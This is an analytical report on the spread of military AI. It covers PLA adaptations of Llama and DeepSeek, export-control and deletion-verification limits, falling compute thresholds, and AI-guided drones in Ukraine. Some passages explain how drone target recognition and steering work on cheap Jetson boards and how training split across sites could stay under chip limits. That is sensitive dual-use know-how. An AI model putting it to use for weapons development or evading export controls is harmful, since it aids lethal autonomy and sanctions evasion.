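In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science. They had further trained a version of Meta's Llama with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They called the result ChatBIT and intended it for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. In the paper, they did not say whether any unit used it. In a separate paper, two researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to work on jamming strategies for electronic warfare.

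Meta's licence prohibited military use, but evidently did not stop these researchers. Days after the report, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. The contractor Scale AI then offered them Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 that it had adapted for military planning and intelligence work.

Chinese military researchers and suppliers have since moved towards DeepSeek. In 2025 a team at Xi'an Technological University claimed that its DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to drive itself. The PLA tenders for translation, document writing and control of unmanned vehicles show that units wanted to buy such systems. These examples are evidence of research, marketing and demand, but not of a weapon in service.

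A firmer case comes from a general hospital of the PLA, which had installed DeepSeek's R1-70B to suggest treatment plans to its doctors, the South China Morning Post reported in March 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made the model by distillation, training the American company Meta's openly released Llama on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own larger R1 model. The PLA could use the result without asking either company.

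Public evidence is thus much better for office and medical work than for combat. Secrecy may be part of the reason. Another is that a weapon that depends on a language model would need far more testing than a medical tool, because a hospital can check a treatment plan before anyone acts on it.

### Why a state cannot prove deletion

If two governments agreed to delete a dangerous military model, each would want proof that the other had done so, but Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

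An inspector can prove that a single device has erased a model file by sending it enough random numbers to fill its entire memory and then asking for them back. If the device returns them all, it had no room left to keep the old file. This works only if the device can't pass the file to another machine during the test, and only for devices the inspector knows about, so it would miss a 1.4-terabyte file on a drive in a safe.

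Normal training makes the problem worse because the developer keeps many copies of the model on different chips at once and regularly saves intermediate versions in case something breaks. Even a tamper-proof log of every copy would not rule out an unrecorded one, since an engineer could try to reconstruct the weights from side effects of the computation, such as the chips' power use. The company that owns the chips could do this more easily than an outsider. Surveillance that starts once the model is known to exist may come too late.

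Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could count missile launchers, and a country that had destroyed one needed a factory and a good deal of time to replace it. But a country that has deleted a model can restore it in hours if one copy survives. Even a government that deletes every copy gets little credit for it, so it has less reason to delete any.

### What export law covers

Governments have controlled the export of software and technical knowledge for decades, so in principle they can do the same for AI models. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explained in 2026 that most countries that supply advanced technology base their lists of controlled goods on the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate their export controls. The lists name physical items, such as missiles and certain sensors, and also cover related software and technology.

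Software needs a licence if an export control list names it, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology, meaning specific information such as blueprints, formulae or models, needs a licence only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance that led governments to list it. An AI model could count as software or technology. Software and information in the public domain are generally exempt, and basic scientific research usually is too.

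Governments can also use catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items because of their intended use or destination. These apply to anything intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them, and to military uses in countries under a UN arms embargo. China is not under such an embargo, so a country that wants to control unlisted exports to the PLA needs its own rules, such as the American military end-user rules.

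The tests give very different results for different kinds of AI, though national authorities don't all interpret them in the same way:

| Test | General language model | Labelled images of military vehicles | Target-recognition model trained on the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Specially designed" software | No, because it has countless civilian uses | Not applicable, because the images are data | Yes, if the developer made it for a listed weapon |
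| "Required" technology | Almost never | Possibly, if a listed weapon needs them to reach its controlled performance | Possibly, for the same reason |
| Public-domain exemption | Covers open weights | Covers a published collection | Usually covers published weights |
| Catch-all controls | Weapons of mass destruction, or military use under a UN embargo | The same | The same |

Export law barely restricts general language models. Open-weight models fall under the public-domain exemption, and closed models have too many uses to count as "specially designed" for any weapon. The law is therefore weakest for the most capable and adaptable models, including those the PLA seeks in its tenders.

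It is less clear whether export law covers the training images. Photographs of tanks are not sensitive in themselves, but someone has spent months drawing a box around every vehicle and noting its type. Brockmann argues that this labelling reveals a purpose, which officials can use as evidence when they classify the data. Control is also easier because arms manufacturers often prepare or commission their own data. But plenty of suitable material is already public. American military researchers released MSTAR, a set of radar images of Soviet-designed vehicles, in the 1990s, and people all over the world still use it to train recognition software.

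The finished target-recognition model is the clearest candidate for control, at least if its developer made it for a particular missile or armed drone. But an exporter could instead sell the kind of program traffic planners buy to find cars and lorries in aerial photographs, and leave the customer to retrain it on pictures of tanks. The exporter would then have sold nothing specially designed for a weapon. SIPRI's Brockmann acknowledges this limit and thinks governments cannot control every widely useful model without seriously disrupting trade and AI development.

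Enforcement is difficult even where the law is clear. *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Bromley and Maletta, 2018) discusses "intangible" transfers, such as emailing a controlled file or explaining a controlled process at a workshop abroad. These often leave no physical trace, so customs officers have nothing to stop and prosecutors have little evidence. Governments depend on companies and universities to keep records of their own emails, uploads and downloads. Brockmann adds that some researchers don't realise they are exporters.

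Bromley and Maletta also note that in past cases of weapons proliferation, stolen or leaked data often had a limited effect unless the recipient also got expert help and controlled equipment. This is still true of a guided weapon, which needs a sensor, an airframe and engineers who can make the recognition software work with both, but much less true of a language model at a headquarters, where the weights and three servers are most of what the buyer needs.

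Brockmann proposes that governments publish guidance on how they interpret the tests, add particularly sensitive kinds of AI to the lists and widen their military end-use controls. He also says that better drafting can't give licensing officers a common standard for refusing exports, because states have never agreed which military uses of AI are unacceptable.

### The American control on closed weights

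The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first attempt to put the weights of general-purpose models on a control list. A new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, 16 times as many as were used to train the example model with 70 billion weights. Exporters would have needed a licence to send them to most countries. The rule exempted all open weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

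No licence can keep a published file inside a country, and these limits avoided that problem. They also tied the American control to decisions by foreign companies. Each time Moonshot or DeepSeek published a better model, the Commerce Department would have had less reason to control American models of the same quality. Open models were three to ten months behind closed ones, so the control would have protected any level of ability for less than a year.

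The threshold was also high. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4. If these estimates are right, the rule would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5, even though GPT-5 scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index.

The control might still have been useful against carelessness, because a company would have had to think about security before storing its best weights in a data centre abroad. It would have done little against spies, who would have ignored the licence requirement, or against distillation, which doesn't involve exporting weights. No company had to comply, because the government never enforced the rule.

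### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried to control the spread of powerful software before. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition. American companies could generally export only products with weak keys, often 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French student using a network of ordinary workstations broke one in about eight days.

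Bromley and Maletta trace the resulting "crypto-wars" to the 1970s and 1980s, and the dispute peaked in the 1990s. Programmers and companies argued that the controls made computers less secure, hurt American business and violated free speech. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann wrote an encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet despite the controls. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters later printed the program's source code as a book, because the rules did not cover books, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

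The industry has won a similar argument more recently. In 2013 the Wassenaar states agreed to control "intrusion software", which attackers use to break into computers. American security researchers objected that the wording also covered their defensive work, and the US government delayed the controls and pushed for a revision.

The comparison with AI holds for published weights, which have spread much as PGP did, but it is weaker for closed ones. Any good programmer could write an encryption program from a published description of the method, so restricting the export of one program achieved little. A competitor can't write out a trillion weights from a description, so it has to train its own model, which requires chips that governments can restrict.

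Companies also had to give customers their encryption software for it to be useful, whereas an AI company can sell a model's answers and keep the weights in its own data centre. The free-speech argument may be weaker for weights. Programmers write source code to express ideas to one another as well as to run machines, but people can't read weights in that way.

In another respect, AI is harder to control than encryption was. American companies complained in the 1990s that foreign competitors would sell strong encryption if American companies could not. Foreign competitors already release open models, and by Raschka's measure the best Chinese one is about three months ahead of the best American one. If the US government banned American companies from publishing weights, the PLA could keep downloading better models from companies in Beijing and Hangzhou.

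## How falling compute needs weaken limits on chips

An army that cannot download the model it wants has to train one, and training a model to any given standard gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of software that sorts photographs into categories. Training such a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

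Part of the saving came from chips that did more arithmetic per dollar. The rest came from algorithmic progress, meaning methods that reach the same result with fewer operations. Export controls can keep new chips out of a country but do little to keep out new methods.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

If one developer needs 10²⁵ operations to train a model that reaches a certain test score, and a year later another needs only 10²⁴, the requirement has fallen by a factor of 10. Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as this yearly factor, *r*. The term "algorithmic progress" may be misleading, because better training data could account for most of the saving, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

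The simplest way to estimate *r* is to choose a test score, find the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them, and draw a line through their compute over time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a Californian institute that studies how governments could restrain AI, does this for models from 2023 to 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same method to check a more complex statistical model. The best-known estimate, which Ho and colleagues published in 2024, also comes from a statistical model and covers language models from 2012 to 2023.

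Other estimates are narrower. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds model size and the amount of data fixed. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates and relies mainly on the falling compute needed to run a model rather than to train it.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly reduction in compute (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
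| Gundlach | Training with fixed data and model size | 1.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running a model | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | The first stage of training, 2012–2023 | 3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Lines through individual models | 2 to 400, median about 10 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all stages of training | 10, probably between 2 and 50 |
| MIRI | Lines through individual models, 2023–2025 | 16 (median) or about 60 (weighted mean) |

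The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Ho and colleagues left out the later stages of training, in which developers now teach models to reason through problems. MIRI included some of those gains and deliberately measured how little compute a later developer needs to match what someone else has already done. Such a developer can use distillation and knows that the goal is reachable. MIRI's measure is more relevant to the spread of military AI, but it doesn't show how fast the leaders would advance without more chips.

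The data are also limited. MIRI's trend line for one score implies that compute needs fall twofold a year, while its line for another implies a fall of nearly 30,000-fold. The steeper line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released a model in the same range that had probably needed far less, a difference too large to be explained by a week's progress. When MIRI repeated the calculation without Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, the mean yearly reduction fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold. MIRI's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. A 60-fold yearly reduction is therefore possible, but it is not a best estimate. Developers who train their models for popular tests also make progress look faster than it is.

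A third reason is that some methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier finding that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They retrained small models without particular innovations and measured how much more compute these models needed. At that scale, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times, even when they included innovations from the literature that they had not tested themselves.

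Most of the missing gain seems to come from the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It cut the compute needed by a factor of about 6 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶, compared with the design it replaced. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to about 10²³ operations, far beyond any run they had tried, so the exact figures are doubtful. But if the pattern holds, a small laboratory gains much less from algorithmic progress than the headline rates suggest.

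Image recognition is closer to what a weapon needs. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute required for 93% accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months, which makes *r* about 2.5.

### What happens to a threshold

If a capability needs 10,000 chips today and the need falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it needs

chips = 10,000 ÷ *r*ᵗ

| *r* | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until one chip is enough |
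|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 6,250 | 3,906 | 2,441 | 19.6 years |
| 3 | 3,333 | 1,111 | 370 | 8.4 years |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 4 years |
| 60 | 167 | 3 | less than 1 | 2.2 years |

"Less than one" means that a single chip would finish early. If the original run took 100 days, one chip would need under five.

A legal threshold has to fall as fast as compute needs do to keep covering the same capability. After three years, the AI Diffusion Rule's limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²⁴ at *r* = 3, which is below the 6.3 × 10²⁴ needed for the example model with 70 billion weights. At *r* = 60 it would have to fall to 4.6 × 10²⁰, which the PLA laboratory's sixteen H100s could complete in about a day. A regulator who kept lowering the threshold would soon be supervising universities and small companies. Barnett thinks governments that wanted to hold AI back for more than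 a few months would also have to restrict research, which goes well beyond anything in the export rules.

Among other things, the example leaves out improvements in the chips themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. At that rate, a buyer who is allowed the new chips could, in three years, get the computing power of the 370 chips for what about 170 cost today.

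The example also omits memory needs and the compute used for experiments, which makes it too pessimistic. Training software commonly keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every weight, so a model with 70 billion weights needs around 14 H100s to hold its working data, however few operations the run takes. A single chip would be practical only if the model shrank as well. Developers also use a lot of compute to find out what works. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs.

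Data can also run short. Better methods often reduce how much a model needs, but they can't supply radar images of an aircraft that nobody outside its own air force has measured. For a specialised military model, such images may be harder to get than chips.

*r* does not have to stay constant, either. AI systems already do part of the research that produces better methods. Tadepalli simulated this feedback under many combinations of assumptions, and in 49% of them progress kept accelerating without any additional chips. He stresses that the 49% is not a probability, and his model ignores the compute that training and experiments require. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, in which better algorithms are useless until a developer has enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, a limit on chips would eventually stop progress.

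### Training spread over many sites

Limits on the size of a data centre are based on the assumption that a large training run needs its chips in one place. Ordinary training does, because the chips have to combine their corrections to the model's weights after every round. For a model with 70 billion weights, one set of corrections at two bytes each is 140 gigabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Training on 15 trillion tokens, at 15 million per round, takes a million rounds, so the transfers alone would take about 35 years.

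Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many rounds before the sites combine their results. With one exchange every 500 rounds, the transfers would take 26 days, and compressing the corrections would reduce that time further.

Both frontier companies and smaller groups publish research on such methods. One result Barnett cites is Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues trained over the internet in 2026 with participants who did not have to trust one another. It has 72 billion weights, about as many as the example model but a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. CSIS mentions reports that Chinese developers already train models across several data centres, which is easier than training over the internet because a few large sites can have fast links between them.

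Splitting a training run across several sites makes the chips harder to notice, though it doesn't help a developer who can't get enough of them. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s at each of ten foreign data centres, each site would be below the limit of about 758 set by the November 2026 rule. Together the chips could train the example model in about a month at a third of their rated speed. The company would be over the limit, because the rule adds up the chips at sites that work as a unit, but each data centre operator would see only its own 700. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the regular exchanges of data between sites, but concedes that a competent adversary might disguise these exchanges.

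### More computing after training

A threshold on training compute also misses the gains a model makes from using more compute when it runs. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and a user can have it try a problem many times and keep the best result. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* says reasoning models are as big an improvement as the Transformer on at least some tests.

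Two models from Alibaba show how this can shift compute from training to use. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. But MIRI found that the newer model cost more to run because it used many more tokens per answer. A regulator who counted only training operations would miss that extra cost.

Some military work can tolerate slow answers. Two H100s running the example model produce about 48 tokens a second, so an answer that takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning would be ready in about 35 minutes. That is fast enough for planning next week's supplies or looking for a flaw in an enemy's software, but far too slow for a drone approaching its target. MIRI also cites research in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, an expense that would hardly deter a government.

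The dependence on inference gives chip limits a new use. Barnett considers it possible that a dangerous task could need so much computing that only a large cluster can do it. If so, controlling large clusters would still help after the model's weights have spread, and would also limit how many such tasks an army can run at once.

### Why the leaders may stay ahead

Chip limits may not keep a given capability out of reach for long, but they could still preserve a lead. Pilz and colleagues argue that a more efficient method helps everyone who can use it, in two ways. Through what they call the access effect, a fixed level of performance costs less each year. Through the performance effect, a fixed budget buys more performance each year. A company with a huge budget reaches a new capability first. Smaller companies and eventually individuals follow, but by then the large company has used the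 same improvements to move on.

This argument is stronger because methods that work best at large scale favour whoever has the most compute, and because leading companies now keep many of their discoveries secret. The compute used to train the largest models has also risen about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu together. Epoch AI doubts that companies like MiniMax and Zhipu can make up a tenfold gap through cleverness, though it thinks distillation may shrink it severalfold.

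How long a lead lasts is a separate matter. If a follower has 1/*G* of the leader's compute and can't get more, it reaches the leader's present level after

*t* = log *G* ÷ log *r* years

A tenfold gap delays the follower by 25 months at *r* = 3, a year at *r* = 10 and less than seven months at *r* = 60. Widening the gap to a hundredfold only doubles these delays, because each tenfold increase in a government's chip advantage adds the same number of months. A follower that keeps acquiring chips catches up with the old level even sooner.

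The evidence so far suggests that the United States leads China by months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range from four to fourteen. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released only ten weeks later, rivalled the best American models on key tests. Amodei may still have been right, because those tests were general and government evaluators found K3 well behind in cyber skills. But armed forces often take years to bring a new system into service, so a seven-month lead may end before they can use it.

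### Which military uses need a lead

Pilz and colleagues make an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling, where further improvement stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now brings little advantage. Much military work has a similar ceiling. A translated radio message is useful once the translation is reliable, and a drone that has lost its radio link needs to stay on course, however well the enemy's drones navigate. A program that can recognise a tank is just as dangerous to the tank's crew if their own side has a better program.

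In other tasks, AI is valuable because it helps beat an opponent, and even a small lead can bring a large reward. Pilz and colleagues give financial trading and lawsuits as examples, but the same is true of much of warfare. An attacker's model has to find a software flaw before the defender's model finds and repairs it. A jamming system has to adapt faster than the radio it is meant to block, and the success of a plan for an offensive depends on how the enemy responds. In these contests, keeping a rival a few months behind could matter a great deal.

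How capable an AI system must be for the same task depends largely on the opponent. Target recognition becomes a contest when the other side uses camouflage and decoys, while attacking a hospital that hasn't updated its computers for years requires only basic competence. Software that would fail against the US Air Force may be good enough against a militia or a city.

A lead in AI doesn't always protect the leader. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. The early protein model AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3.

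Chip controls can therefore partly deliver the large lead that some American officials want, at least in contests between frontier models. But the diplomats in Geneva are dealing with autonomous weapons, which mostly need only to be good enough. If image recognition keeps improving at its earlier rate, the compute needed to train it to a given accuracy will fall to about a sixth by the end of 2028, when the expert group is due to finish its draft.

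## How AI runs on cheap chips inside weapons

A weapon that doesn't need the best AI can run on very modest hardware. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that the drone's operators had programmed it to fly to the petrol station and left it to choose the exact target, probably propane tanks. In drones from attacks like this one, Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer for robots and smart cameras that costs a few hundred dollars and has a main circuit board smaller than a credit card.

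### From the camera to the controls

The pilot of an ordinary attack drone watches its video over a radio link and sends steering commands back. Jammers drown these signals in noise, and even without jamming the link often fails in the last few hundred metres, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings. On-board AI can take over when the link fails.

The camera typically supplies 30 images a second. Software shrinks each one, often to 640 by 640 pixels, and passes it to a recognition model, which draws boxes around the objects it was trained to find. Each box has a label, such as "lorry", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A tracking program matches the boxes in one image with those in the next, so that the drone stays on the same lorry when another drives past. If a tree briefly hides the lorry, the program estimates where it will reappear.

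To steer, the software measures how far the target is from the centre of the image. With a lens that covers 90 degrees, a target 100 pixels to the right of the centre is about 17 degrees off the drone's heading. The flight controller, which sets the motors and rudders, turns the drone to reduce that angle, and the loop starts again with the next image.

Some drones have no recognition model. The Molniya, a Russian drone made largely of foam and plywood, originally had only a basic homing system. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) explains that with this system, the operator marks a target and the software follows that patch of contrast and movement without identifying what it is. The drones in Zaporizhzhia were Molniyas with a better computer, which let them pick a target themselves.

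Cameras can also replace satellite navigation, which both sides jam. The software compares the camera's view of the ground with stored pictures of the route. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* describes this as the likely method of the V2U, another Russian attack drone. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia found such pictures in the Jetson's memory.

The models are tiny compared with those behind chatbots. The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, an open-source object detector that anyone can download in sizes from about 2 million to 87 million weights. The "small" version has 7.2 million weights, about a ten-thousandth as many as the example model with 70 billion, and takes up 14 megabytes at two bytes per weight. It needs roughly 16.5 billion operations per image, or about half a trillion operations a second to process 30 images a second.

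Training a model takes more computing power than running it, but still very little. YOLOv5's developers say the small version trains in two days on a single Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. The V100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,000 and a performance density of about 2.5, a combination too low to trigger the American licence requirement for exporting AI chips to China. Adapting a trained model to recognise new kinds of vehicle takes even less time.

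A team in Ukraine's defence ministry had volunteers and companies label combat footage to a common standard for training AI models, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A drone maker can ask for footage that matches its own camera and flying height, then train its model on the ministry's platform without taking the data away. The team found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were more accurate than a single large model.

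The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt offers Mushtra-E, a system that retrains recognition models on the user's own footage. One version is for units in the field, so a drone's AI may be retrained on a few computers near the front rather than in a data centre.

### How the boards score

Here are the TPP scores (speed times bit length) of two versions of the Jetson Orin in their fastest mode, with Nvidia's H100 for comparison:

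| | Speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano 8GB | 33 at 8 bits | 33 × 8 = 264 | 7–25 watts |
| Jetson Orin NX 16GB | 78 at 8 bits | 78 × 8 = 624 | 10–40 watts |
| H100 | 989 at 16 bits | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | Up to 700 watts |

The Orin NX's performance score is about an eighth of the 4,800 limit for chips not meant for data centres. It is also below 1,600, where the stricter data-centre rules start. The small YOLOv5 model uses less than 2% of the Orin Nano's rated speed. Real programs never reach the rated speed, but this still leaves plenty of capacity for tracking and navigation.

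Washington could lower the limit, but not far enough to be useful, because a limit that covered the Orin Nano would probably cover recent iPhones too. Apple rates the AI circuits in those phones at 35 trillion operations a second. If that refers to 8-bit numbers, as such ratings usually do, the phones have a TPP of 280, slightly more than the Orin Nano. Some drones need even less computing power. According to *Ukrainian Drones*, autonomy software often runs on off-the-shelf microcomputers like the Raspberry Pi, which schools use to teach programming.

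Price is a bigger obstacle than the law. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* lists the Jetson in the V2U at $249. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300, so adding the board would have nearly doubled the price of a single-use drone. That probably explains why the cheap versions got the simpler homing system.

### How many there are and how well they work

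Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. Orders have grown since, though most of the public figures come from the companies that sell the equipment:

| Equipment | Number | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Auterion guidance modules for Ukraine, under a Pentagon contract | 33,000 | Seller |
| Shrike drones with Auterion's Skynode S module, from July 2026 | 50,000 | Seller |
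| Helsing HF-1 drones for Ukraine | 1,950 delivered, 2,050 to come | Seller |
| Russian Molniya-2 launches, September 2025 | About 2,200 | Russian press, via Bondar |

Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones* and Janes (2026) give the Auterion figures, and Odessa Journal gives the Helsing figures. These figures are small compared with Ukraine's total production of first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a live video feed. Ukraine produced 3 million of them in 2025, according to its defence minister (Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine*), so the 50,000 Shrikes would be less than 2% of that total.

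But the table leaves out Ukrainian suppliers. Litnarovych reports that one of them, The Fourth Law, makes the TFL-1 module, which became standard on the widely used Vyriy-10 drone. According to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), short-range drones began using AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, and drones that attack supply roads up to about 240 kilometres behind the front did so in 2026.

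A person still chooses the target for nearly all of these drones. CSIS concluded in March 2025 that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield. A year later, Bondar judged that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukraine's former defence minister says Ukraine has also tested self-targeting drones in Russian-held Crimea. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed claim that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight as early as mid-2024.

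The best-known figure on effectiveness also comes from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. If each drone hits with probability *p*, an army needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average, or about 7 at 15% and 1.3 at 75%. This roughly matches another CSIS figure, that autonomous navigation reduces the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. But both figures come from a study based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and success means landing within a "reasonable radius" rather than hitting a particular point.

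The Fourth Law claims a smaller gain, of two to four times. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that the TFL-1 steers the drone over the last 400 to 500 metres and that the first ten test launches all hit. Ten launches are too few to establish much, since a drone that hits 74% of the time would hit all ten in about one of every twenty series of ten launches.

DW describes reports that many of Helsing's newer HX-2 drones crashed soon after take-off in 2025 tests with Ukrainian soldiers, and that few hit their targets. Helsing disputes this. AI guidance almost certainly helps against jamming, since both armies keep paying for it, but the claim of a fourfold improvement comes from people with an interest in the result.

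### American chips under sanctions

American rules allow ordinary Chinese companies to buy on-board chips, but the rules for Russia are much stricter. Since Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies have banned nearly all chip exports to Russia, even of weak chips. Jetson modules have still kept turning up in Russian weapons.

Ukrainian military intelligence found a Jetson Orin in the V2U and, in June 2025, another alongside an infrared camera in a new version of the Shahed-136 attack drone (Khrystoforov (2025), in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*). In August 2026 it reported another in the S-71M Monochrome, a new cruise missile, but said only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI (Levytska (2026), in *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile*).

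OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* identifies the missile's module as an Orin NX 16GB. The module's markings date it to March 2025, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), so Russia cannot have taken it from a stockpile built before the sanctions.

Ukraine is a party to the war and publishes these finds partly to get suppliers cut off, but Nvidia confirmed that photographs taken by New York Times reporters in Zaporizhzhia showed Jetson Orins. The company says that it does not sell them in Russia, that resellers offer them widely, and that it cannot track each device after sale.

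Bondar used the Ukrainian intelligence database to count 705 AI-relevant parts in Russian drones. US-headquartered companies made 57% of the 465 processors, 69% of the 122 memory parts and 38% of the 118 sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9% of the total. The count includes every processor that could in theory run some AI, so it is better evidence of where Russia's electronics come from than of how autonomous its drones are.

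These shares seem to conflict with descriptions of the V2U as a mostly Chinese drone because the two are based on different parts. The V2U's motors, batteries and power electronics are Chinese, but its main computer is American, and Bondar counted only the parts that sense, compute or store data. She also classified parts by the location of the manufacturer's headquarters, not by the route they took to Russia. Ukrainian authorities say that about 60% of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive through China. Indian companies have been able to export restricted electronics to Russia legally because India has not joined the sanctions.

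Smuggling is easier because the quantities are small. Most of the 2,200 Molniya-2s launched in September 2025 surely did not carry a $249 Jetson, but if all of them had, the boards would have cost about $550,000 in total and fitted in a small van.

Sanctions still cause Russia some trouble. Ukrainian intelligence believes that Russian industry cannot yet fully replace foreign high-tech parts. Buying them through resellers presumably costs more and takes longer. But cutting off Nvidia completely would not end autonomous targeting. The AI circuits in the RK3588, a chip designed by the Chinese company Rockchip, are rated at 6 trillion operations a second, 12 times what the small YOLOv5 model needs.

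### What an inspector can see

If governments cannot keep the chips out of weapons, they might agree on what the weapons may do and send inspectors to check. The Zaporizhzhia case shows how much evidence inspectors would need to establish that a drone was autonomous. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists what convinced the investigators there. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and a group of about six flew without transmitting any radio signal. The Jetson's memory was unencrypted, so experts could read which targets the software was meant to recognise.

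The case is strong, but the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The reporters saw Nvidia computers in two other drones.

An inspector at a depot in peacetime would have less evidence. A missing antenna suggests that a drone is autonomous, although a drone flown through a fibre-optic cable doesn't need one either. Nor does having an antenna rule out autonomy. V2U drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems through which an operator could fly them, while those intercepted in October and November had none. But in May of that year, according to one report that Bondar cites, seven V2Us left their planned route, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians, and then attacked. If the report is right, the V2U was choosing its own targets when it may still have had a modem.

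The computer inside a drone doesn't determine whether a person approves each attack. The German company Quantum Systems puts Jetson Orins in its Vector reconnaissance drones, which find targets for Ukrainian forces while people decide what to attack. Even in the same drone, the difference between remote approval and autonomy can be a single condition in the program. After finding a tank, the software might wait for the operator to confirm, or it might attack once its confidence score passes 0.8.

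So the inspector would have to read the software. States have reason to refuse access, because the code and model would also show which vehicles the weapon fails to recognise and what camouflage defeats it. Ukraine encrypts its drone software to stop Russia from copying it. Lamberth and Scharre hope future methods might verify how a program behaves without revealing its contents.

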